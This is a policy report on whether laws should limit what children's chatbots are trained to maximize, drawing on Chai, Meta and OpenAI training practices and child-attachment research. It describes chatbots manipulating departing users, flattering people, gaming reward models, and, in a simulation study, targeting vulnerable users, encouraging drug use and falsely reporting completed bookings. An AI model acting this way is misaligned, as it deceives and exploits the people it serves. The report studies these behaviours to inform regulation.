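# Regulating what AI products for children are trained to maximize

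## What a chatbot is trained to maximize, and the kinds of law that could limit it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Companion chatbots can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. Roughly half of teenagers report using a companion chatbot, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily, according to figures that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) cited in its analysis of a chatbot bill. American legislators have reacted quickly. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, and California and New York enacted laws on chatbots and minors that autumn.

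Both laws mainly govern what a chatbot may say to a child and which features it may have. A legislature could also intervene earlier by regulating the optimization objective, which is the measure a company tries to increase when it trains a chatbot or chooses between versions of the product. Whether that would work depends on how companies build chatbots and at which stages they use such a measure.

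### From raw text to a released product

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they break a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), show a neural network an incomplete sequence, and have it predict the next token. After each wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error. The resulting language model can continue almost any kind of text, including a clingy lover's lines in a novel. Pre-training maximizes only the accuracy of these predictions and does not involve users.

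Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or a companion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. People cannot rate every response, so developers commonly collect a sample of human judgments, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its scores as reward signals for the chatbot.

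In the standard version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to an earlier copy of itself. Training raises the average value of

r(x, y) − β·D

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to message x, D measures how far the chatbot's habits have drifted from the earlier copy, and β sets the price of drifting. A small β means a hard push towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Nothing in the formula determines what that is. It could be correctness, or a thumbs-up, or the chance that the user sends another message (the companion app Chai has published a reward model of this last sort).

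Post-training usually produces several candidate versions, and the company finally has to choose between them. OpenAI puts its candidates through automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. It then runs an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

### Four places where an objective can sit

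A chatbot's objective can come from the company's stated purpose, the training signal, the choice of training data or the decision to launch. ChatGPT's history in 2025 has an example of each.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. Drawing on interviews with staff, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that an internal memo two months after the post set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A stated purpose doesn't change a model by itself, but employees can learn from it which metric their work should improve.

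The most familiar way to shape what a chatbot maximizes is through its training signal. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

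Data selection is easier to overlook. A company can keep only the conversations that ran long or pleased the user and train a model to imitate them, without using a reward model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the April problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. This may be the same thumbs-up signal, described differently. If so, the distinction between signal and data means little in practice, and a rule that named only one of them would be easy to sidestep.

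OpenAI also had to decide which version of its April update to ChatGPT to launch. Several candidates did well on tests of intelligence and safety, and one was the clear winner of the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought that this version did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, and has since called that the wrong decision.

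This last place is enough on its own to maximize engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. Suppose a company trains five versions of a chatbot for accuracy alone, and their daily return rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The version with the highest rate will on average be about 1.2 points above the mean. If the company releases that version, builds the next five from it and repeats this through five updates, the return rate will rise by almost six points, assuming the tests measure it accurately and the gains carry over. An engineer could truthfully testify that nobody trained the chatbot for engagement, since no reward model scored return visits, even though the company selected for engagement in all five updates.

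### Proxies, and what happens under pressure

A return visit is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the company cares about but cannot observe directly, such as usefulness or enjoyment. According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true value of a reply minus its proxy score. Early in training, a high score correlates with quality, but optimization later finds unusual replies that score well for superficial reasons.

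The developer of a hypothetical reading app for eight-year-olds wants children to learn words but can only count minutes spent in the app. The app offers three kinds of session. A guided story lasts 20 minutes and teaches nine words. An easy story lasts 14 minutes and teaches six. In a prize chase, the child taps through pages to collect stickers, which takes 30 minutes and teaches one word. At first, prize chases are rare, so longer sessions generally teach more words. The developer then has the software favour whatever adds minutes.

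| | Guided story | Easy story | Prize chase | Average minutes | Average words learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 49% | 49% | 2% | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| After a mild push | 80% | 16% | 4% | 19.4 | 8.2 |
| After a hard push | 10% | 0% | 90% | 29.0 | 1.8 |

Minutes rise at every step, while learning rises and then collapses. A developer who watched only the minutes would see steady improvement. The example's structure comes from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), where a reply that makes up 2% of the original output earns the highest reward (0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48) but is the least acceptable of the three. The pattern also occurs outside toy cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarizes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a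 better one.

In the case in the middle row of the table, a flat ban on optimizing for minutes would have prevented both the collapse and the earlier gain. To allow mild optimization, legislators would have to define how hard a company may optimize, which is far harder than defining which measure it may use.

Companion apps provide a real example of the gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who were told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the difference, and for some other tactics anger accounted for part of the extra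 messages. A company that used conversation length as its proxy for enjoyment would have counted all of these longer conversations as successes.

### Four kinds of rule, applied to one reply

One farewell in that experiment included the words "Please don't leave, I need you!" Commercial products use similar lines. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps and judged 37% of the replies from five of them manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The New York sponsor's memo also describes chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty and stay, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Suppose a ten-year-old types that she has to go to dinner, and the chatbot answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

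A *content rule* governs what a product may say or show, so it would forbid the reply itself. California's new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from "discouraging the child from taking breaks". An inspector can check this by reading transcripts, without knowing how the chatbot was trained. The weakness of such a rule is that other wording can replace what it forbids. The promise of one more thing to say contains no plea and arguably discourages nothing, yet it held adults for 98 seconds, compared with 42 for the plea. If the company still rewards long conversations, training will tend to produce whatever effective wording the rule still allows.

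A *feature rule* targets a design element, such as simulated emotion or push notifications. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed on October 28, prohibits companion features for minors that suggest human emotions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. This would rule out a chatbot telling a minor "I need you". California's law adds default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which would limit the damage from any wording. Content rules and feature rules overlap, since New York defines most of its forbidden features by the outputs they generate. The reach of such a rule is also unclear. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

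An *objective rule* limits what a company may train or select a product to maximize. It might bar companies from using children's conversation length or return visits as a reward, to filter training data, or to choose which version to release. This would remove the pressure that favours the plea and any substitute for it. But the plea would remain lawful if it came from another source, such as novels in the pre-training data or a needy character written by a user. The audit of the six apps recorded only outputs, so it cannot show which source was responsible. Enforcing the rule would require access to the company's training records and launch decisions.

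Neither state has enacted such a rule. New York comes closest, but its ban applies to outputs, specifically those that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". It appears to allow optimization that does not override the guardrails. A June draft of California's bill defined sycophancy by its "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", but the enacted text refers instead to excessive praise or flattery and does not mention engagement.

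An *outcome rule* attaches duties or liability to effects on users, however those effects arise. California's law is partly an outcome rule, because it imposes a duty to assess and mitigate foreseeable harms, including severe psychological harm to a reasonable child. One late dinner is not that kind of harm, so a pure outcome rule would not cover the plea until a child had, for example, withdrawn from friends over many months, and someone would then have to prove the cause. The advantage of an outcome rule is that the legislature doesn't have to guess how harm will arise. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, regards safe design as the right goal but wants large penalties now for injuring children, because they would change companies' business models. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms,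 and warns that blunter laws could cut children off from useful tools. On that view, an objective rule would need evidence that the measure it bans does harm.

### Why children, and which products

Adults also stay when a chatbot pleads with them. Among those in the experiment who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Lawmakers have three reasons to treat children separately. First, young children have a limited understanding of persuasive intent. Regulators of television advertising gathered much of the evidence for this, and New York's statute allows for it by judging deception by the standard of minors who may be "credulous and unthinking". Second, children have weaker self-control, which is a reason for time limits. Third, they lack the legal capacity to consent. An adult may knowingly choose a flattering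 companion, whereas California lets only a parent change a child's protective defaults. De Freitas and colleagues tested no children, so we don't know from this evidence how much longer a child would stay than an adult.

It also matters whether a company made the product for children. For a talking toy or a reading app, nearly all the usage data come from children, and a rule about children's engagement covers the whole business. But children also use general products such as ChatGPT. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the child protections.

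That solution suits settings such as time limits, which a company can turn on or off for each account. A training objective is harder to vary by account, because the same trained model may serve a ten-year-old and a forty-year-old. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between prohibiting companies from optimizing models on children's behaviour and prohibiting them from giving children models optimized on anyone's behaviour. Under the first rule, OpenAI could lawfully have released its April 2025 update to children if only adults had supplied the feedback and taken part in the A/B test.

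## How Chai, Meta and OpenAI trained chatbots on users' reactions

Companies seldom publish what they do with records of their users' behaviour, but Chai Research has done so for a companion app, Meta for characters on social media and OpenAI for a general assistant. Their accounts show which reactions a company can turn into a score, and how a chatbot changes once it is trained to raise that score. They can't show how children responded, because none of the companies separated children from adults in what it published.

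### Chai's reward for keeping a conversation going

On Chai's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company made these chatbots more engaging. They assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it for longer and return more often, which would make both behaviours fair proxies for enjoyment.

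Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages that a user sends in a session:

mean conversation length = user messages in all sessions ÷ number of sessions

Three sessions with 2, 5 and 20 user messages have a mean of 9, so one long session can dominate the average. On one day in October 2022, half of all Chai conversations ended within ten messages, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. Because these outliers made the average unstable, Irvine and colleagues left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. That is statistically defensible, but it means the company's main measure excluded the longest conversations, which a regulator would most want to know about.

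An average over sessions doesn't show which of a chatbot's replies were good, so Chai labeled each reply by what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, any answer from the user was enough. K = 2 did better in live tests, but the paper has a placeholder where the size of the improvement should be. Chai assembled 50 million partial conversations to draw the labels from, and nobody had to read or rate them.

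Suppose a child asks for a story about a dragon. After the chatbot's third reply she writes that she has to go to dinner, and after the fourth she writes "bye". With K = 2, the labels are as follows.

| Chatbot's reply | User messages that follow it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Begins the story | 4 | Engaging |
| 2. Introduces the dragon | 3 | Engaging |
| 3. Describes the dragon's cave | 2 | Engaging |
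| 4. Wishes her a good dinner | 1 | Not engaging |
| 5. Says goodbye | 0 | Not engaging |

(The table follows the paper's verbal definition. In the printed formula the ranges for the two labels overlap, so the fourth reply would get both.)

Chai trained a reward model on millions of such labels. Given a conversation so far and a possible next reply, the model estimated the chance that the reply would be engaging. Chai then used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot drafted N replies to each message (normally four), the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one. Chai never adjusted the chatbot itself to raise the score. A statute that forbade companies to train a chatbot to prolong conversations might therefore not cover this system, because Chai trained only the reward model for that purpose.

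The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%. The largest gain in the paper's text and tables is 54%, and about 17 percentage points of that came from switching to a different underlying chatbot. To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models, or with none, and counted how many users were still chatting on the thirtieth day.

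| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have stayed for a month, a 30% gain means 13 would stay. The middle row relies on a button that lets users discard a reply and request another, so its reward model was trained to steer the chatbot away from replies that users reject. This raised retention far more than the model that predicted whether users would continue the conversation. The result is hard to distinguish statistically from the combined one because each figure has a margin of about 4.5 points.

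A ban on conversation length as a target would have left Chai free to pursue most of its gain in retention by other means, such as avoiding replies that users reject. That outcome might satisfy someone whose main worry is manipulation, because avoiding those replies is closer to giving users what they want, but it would not satisfy someone who worries about how many months a child spends with a companion. Users' explicit ratings also differed from their behaviour. A reward model that predicted the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

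### What the reward does to a goodbye

Irvine and colleagues didn't study farewells, so the effect on them has to be inferred from the method. The fourth reply in the dragon conversation was the right thing to tell a child on her way to dinner, but the procedure marked it as a failure. If the chatbot had instead hinted that the dragon was hiding something she would never guess, she might have asked what it was, read the answer and then written "bye". Those two messages would have made the hint count as engaging, because the label records only whether she kept typing.

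A good reward model can partly allow for the fact that dinner, not the reply, ended the conversation. Its input includes the earlier messages, so it can learn that any reply to "I have to go" is unlikely to get two more answers. But best-of-N selection compares drafts written in reply to the same message, so this lowers the scores of all the drafts, and the selection still picks the one with the best chance of keeping her in the conversation. Chai's threshold of two messages lies between the averages that De Freitas and colleagues measured after a plain farewell and after a promise of one more thing.

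Selection alone can make a rare hook common. Suppose that the chatbot drafts one in 10% of its replies to a goodbye, and that the reward model always prefers it. With four drafts, the chance that at least one contains a hook is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

so the child now sees a hook in about a third of her goodbyes instead of a tenth. With sixteen drafts it would be 81%. Irvine and colleagues tried sixteen and found that conversations grew by a further 14%, but they kept to four because of the computing cost and because users leave when replies are slow. Nobody at the company would have to write a manipulative line, or even know that the chatbot produces them. Chai had fine-tuned its chatbot on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue made it bland, and pleas not to leave are common enough there.

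The size of the effect at Chai is unknown, but some evidence suggests it was modest. Of the five apps in which De Freitas and colleagues later found manipulative farewells, Chai had the lowest rate. The company may have changed its system by then, or the other half of the combined label may have helped, since a child who dislikes being held back can discard the reply. The direction of the incentive is clearer. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that a chatbot let conversations end naturally and express no neediness or distress when the user leaves. A company that followed this advice while using Chai's labels would be working against its own reward model.

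### Meta's hearts, and an assistant that said goodbye too often

Training on a different signal can reverse the pull at the end of a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%.

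Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a reply a heart, and used its scores in reinforcement learning alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared a version trained without the heart score with two others, one that gave it a small weight and one that gave it three times that weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose from about one per thousand replies by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Helpfulness, as scored by its own reward model, fell by 4% and 16%.

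The replies became more cheerful and began to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the heaviest weight, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some cases the assistant answered a greeting with a farewell, or repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. This happened because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one.

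So Chai's continuation label penalizes a chatbot for letting the child go to dinner, while Meta's hearts reward it for sending her there, perhaps before she has asked to leave. Both companies chose their signal with retention in mind. Legislators who want to ban "optimizing for engagement" would have to decide whether a heart counts as engagement, and they couldn't tell from how the chatbot responds to a goodbye. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses that worry legislators. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to offset this.

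### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the language model behind these characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of users' engagement.

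Breadth is the average share of the test period on which a user was active. Depth is the total activity per user, counting only users who were active. Suppose the test lasts a week, the unit is a day, and the activity is sending messages. One user chats on all seven days and sends 70 messages in total, another sends two messages on a single day, and a third never opens the app. Breadth is then (7/7 + 1/7 + 0) ÷ 3, or 38%, and depth is 72 ÷ 2, or 36 messages. A chatbot can raise depth without attracting new users by getting existing users to send more messages.

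Meta based its main reward on annotators' choices and didn't use these numbers as the training signal. The annotators, who were trained workers, compared two replies to the same message and picked the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Nie and colleagues also built models of five user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-down ratings and written complaints, but found most of them unreliable and kept two. One, p(continue), estimates the chance that the user writes again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1. The other estimates the chance of a thumbs-up.

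These two user signals influenced Meta's characters through the choice of training data. For each of many recent messages from users, Meta had its models draft several replies, then ranked the drafts partly by these signals. If the best draft scored above a threshold, it became an example for the next generation of models to imitate. Whether people kept writing therefore shaped the characters, although it wasn't a reward in reinforcement learning. A reader could easily get this wrong, because an earlier passage of the paper describes the reward as a composite that includes the models of user behaviour. An inspector who asked only about "the reward" could conclude either that it included these signals or that it didn't.

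User signals were kept out of reinforcement learning because a model would exploit their flaws. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up as they end a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups learns to flatter. They also found that people give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question, which favours long answers over questions.

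Engagement had its most direct influence at the point of release. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, typically with a tenth of traffic in each group. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from the fourteenth version, and 19.4% in depth, from the thirteenth. According to the abstract, seven of the eight released versions were improvements, but the results by version show gains on both measures for six. Meta also used this kind of test to choose between training methods, and replaced one reinforcement-learning algorithm with another that produced 1.5% more breadth. Nie and colleagues credit part of the tenth version's gain to a feature that let the character decide when to send a picture. A rule about reward signals would not cover the choice of algorithm or the addition of the picture feature.

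In the live test of the twelfth version, depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model rated that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. The chatbot had learned to get high ratings from the reward model in ways that people didn't care for. Nie and colleagues then decided that a new version should beat the old one in no more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally in about 60%.

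This ceiling is interesting for lawmakers because it sets a numerical limit on how hard a company optimizes its chatbot, but it is a poor model for a statute. Meta chose 65% because engagement suffered above it, so the ceiling protects the company's goal and not the user. Meta also applied it loosely. The fourteenth version reached 68.1% with one of Meta's two reward models and had the largest gain in breadth of any version.

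Automatic classifiers screen characters when people create them, messages and replies during live conversations, and user data before Meta samples it. The system rejects any character that fails a required check. New models also have to pass red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Separate filters remove identifying information. These measures are meant to block forbidden content and protect privacy. Nie and colleagues tracked characteristics such as emoji use, preachiness and wrongful refusals from version to version, but they did not track dependence or whether people wished they had stopped sooner.

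The paper never mentions minors or users' ages, so it doesn't show whether teenagers' conversations helped train the characters or whether teenagers took part in the A/B tests. Those would be the first facts to establish under a rule that bars companies from optimizing on children's behaviour.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests how such a rule could fall short. To stop the characters from overusing emojis, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that it could no longer favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations it was trained on. If a company stopped rewarding clinginess but kept training on old, clingy conversations, its chatbot might still become clingier.

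### OpenAI's thumbs-up

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering had no training target called engagement. It added users' ratings as a signal, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A regulator reviewing each signal separately might have approved them all.

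Accounts of the warnings before the launch differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some thought the model felt "slightly off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected more strongly. According to three employees, that team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

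OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It restored the late-March version, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics and coding.

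In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two explanations, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later that week it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. By August it had changed how it used feedback, without publishing the details, and had added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These changes affected weighting and procedure, but OpenAI still used user ratings as a signal and continued to track return visits. Also in August, it released GPT-5, which was less validating. By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in the message that linked to the goal of 5% more daily users.

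### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

OpenAI defends its attention to return visits by saying that people come back to what helps them. It argued in its August post that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe long term, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI calls the aim "healthy engagement".

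This argument has some merit, since people usually drop a tool they get nothing from, and a trick that gets a user to send one more message may not keep them for another month. Chai's results also suggest this, because the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. If a legislature had to let companies maximize either conversation length or thirty-day retention, these results would favour retention.

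The April update is the obvious counterexample, since flattery raised the number of return visits, which was meant to measure usefulness, and this helped the update win its A/B test. OpenAI withdrew it within days, so there is no long-run figure to show whether users would have tired of the flattery, as the company could argue. Meta's tests lasted a week, and even Chai's thirty-day results can't distinguish enjoyment from habit.

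A company can't infer from a small gain in the measure that a model's behaviour has otherwise changed little. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In the social media setting, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Simulated audiences are a weak guide to real ones, and a percentage increase can look large when the starting rate is low.

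The defence is weaker when the user is a child. An adult who subscribes for a year has at least decided that the product is worth the money, but a ten-year-old does not pay and does not reliably know what the chatbot is for. Return visits would be better evidence if the company could compare them with an independent measure. The maker of a reading app, for example, could show that children who return more often also read better. It is hard to say what the independent measure would be for a companion chatbot, whose purpose is company.

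### Training that finds the users it can manipulate

ChatGPT users all got the same flattering model, which is one reason complaints came so fast. A model that flattered only the users who liked flattery would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training on user feedback can produce such a model.

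The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users played by another language model, which also supplied the feedback. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards the conversations with especially good feedback and away from those with especially bad feedback. The situations included a therapy chat with someone tempted by drugs or violence and a request to book a ticket with a booking tool that didn't work. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and reporting bookings it had never made.

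In that first experiment every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which most users approved of honest advice and a minority approved of having their habits encouraged. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and earlier remarks. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else proper advice.

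Treating a minority of users differently gets a chatbot the most thumbs-ups however small the minority is, as long as the model can identify them. If two out of 100 users give a thumbs-up for encouragement and the other 98 for honest advice, a chatbot that is honest with everybody gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everybody gets two. A chatbot that encourages only those two users and is honest with the rest gets all 100. This raises the average rating only from 98% to 100%, so a company that watches averages would see a slightly better product.

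The change also didn't show up on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. The researchers tried mixing conventional safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved benchmark scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, and the chatbot stopped lying about bookings. But it learned instead to talk people out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter didn't recognize as harmful.

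The experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their set-ups are unrealistic. They did find the same pattern in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) complicates their findings about remedies. It uses similar therapy and politics settings, again with some users who can be gamed, and concludes that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour depending on how the environment is designed.

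The evidence from human subjects has weakened. Williams and colleagues cited a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback seemed to make models better at misleading evaluators. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published by ICLR Blogposts, describes an attempt to repeat part of the study, with Carroll as an adviser. In the original set-up, the model had to answer questions about stories that the code had cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. With the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. The replication covered one task and didn't repeat the tests on people. Its conclusions concern feedback from paid annotators, and the post accepts that optimizing for users' own feedback has misled people in real products.

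This difference between annotators and users matters for a rule about children. The model usually has no information about an annotator, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to each of them. Williams and colleagues did not simulate children, but like the minority of users in their simulations, a child using a general assistant is recognizable from what she writes. Her spelling, homework and mentions of her parents indicate that she is a child even if the company never asks her age. If children reward flattery more readily than adults do, training on all users' feedback could teach a model to flatter children in particular, and averages across users would hide this.

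A company that excluded children's feedback would no longer directly reward its model for pleasing children, but the model would still keep what it had learned from adults who write or behave like children. Training on annotators' judgments avoids more of the problem, and Meta's characters show that a company can build a popular product that way. But the result still depends on what annotators are asked to judge, and Meta asked them which reply was more engaging.

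## Children's attachment to characters, robots and chatbots

The case for regulating what children's chatbots maximize depends on four claims: that children form emotional bonds with artificial characters, that these bonds make them use a product more, that the bonds harm them, and that training for engagement strengthens the bonds. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a child may love a character who teaches her to add, or spend hours on a word game she has no feelings about. Psychologists have good evidence for the first claim. The evidence for the other three is weaker, and much of it comes from studies of adults.

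### What changes when the character can answer

In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the term parasocial interaction for what happens between television viewers and a performer who addresses them directly. The viewer feels drawn into a face-to-face relationship, although the performer can neither see nor hear her. Horton and Wohl called this a "simulacrum of conversational give and take", a phrase that Hippel (2003) quotes in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, a German survey of the theory. A viewer can leave at any time and feels less responsible for the relationship than she would for a friendship, but Horton and Wohl considered these only differences of degree. The lack of real reciprocity sets the relationship apart. She can choose between performers but can't change what any of them offers her, and they have to guess how she is reacting.

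Horton and Wohl regarded such relationships as normal, and expected them to supplement people's friendships and replace those friendships only in extreme cases. Hippel complains that many later researchers defined the relationships by the extreme case, as compensation for missing friends. Defining attachment to chatbots the same way would assume the harm instead of looking for it.

A chatbot doesn't fit the original theory well. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* calls television one-sided because the viewer's reactions can't reach the performer. Chatbots can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts it, and this makes people more likely to see social cues in the replies and to respond socially. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, repeated conversations also give the relationship a shared past, because teenagers come to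 expect the companion to remember certain things, speak in a certain way and respond to a recurring worry as it did before. The teenagers in that study used the same system for recognition, caregiving, role-play and rehearsing relationships, so the study treats the bond as a distinctive kind of relationship rather than a human friendship in a new medium.

Horton and Wohl observed that the more a performer seems to adjust to the audience's supposed response, the more the audience tends to respond as expected. The performer had to imagine that response, but the chatbot companies Chai and Meta can record how users respond and change their products accordingly.

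### Learning from a character the child loves

Many experiments on young children's bonds come from researchers who hope to use the bonds for teaching. Children under two have trouble applying what they see on a screen to real objects, so Lauricella, Gola and Calvert (2011) tested whether a familiar character would help. They studied 48 toddlers, all 21 months old, and showed most of them a video of a character putting objects in order of size. Toddlers who had watched Elmo from *Sesame Street* then did the task better than toddlers who had watched DoDo, a character who meant less to them.

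Elmo and DoDo differ in more than familiarity, so the next experiment made an unfamiliar character familiar. Georgetown University's Children's Digital Media Center summarizes the experiment in *Recently Completed STEM Studies*. For three months, starting at 18 months of age, toddlers played with the character and watched its videos. At 21 months they watched it demonstrate the ordering task, and they did significantly better than toddlers who had seen no demonstration. Toddlers who met the character only in the demonstration did not do significantly better than those who had seen none. Among toddlers who knew the character, those who had nurtured it more during play also scored higher.

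A third experiment, again with 48 toddlers, used interactive toys. Some toddlers had a toy personalized to them, others had the same kind of toy without personalization, and a control group saw no demonstration. Only the toddlers with personalized toys learned significantly more than the control group, and over the three months they became more nurturing towards the toy. The advantage of personalization is uncertain, because the researchers didn't compare the two toy groups directly, and with so few toddlers in each group, chance could easily have made one comparison with the control group significant and not the other. Still, the result is a reason for caution about banning personalization in products for young children, since it may have strengthened both the bond and the learning.

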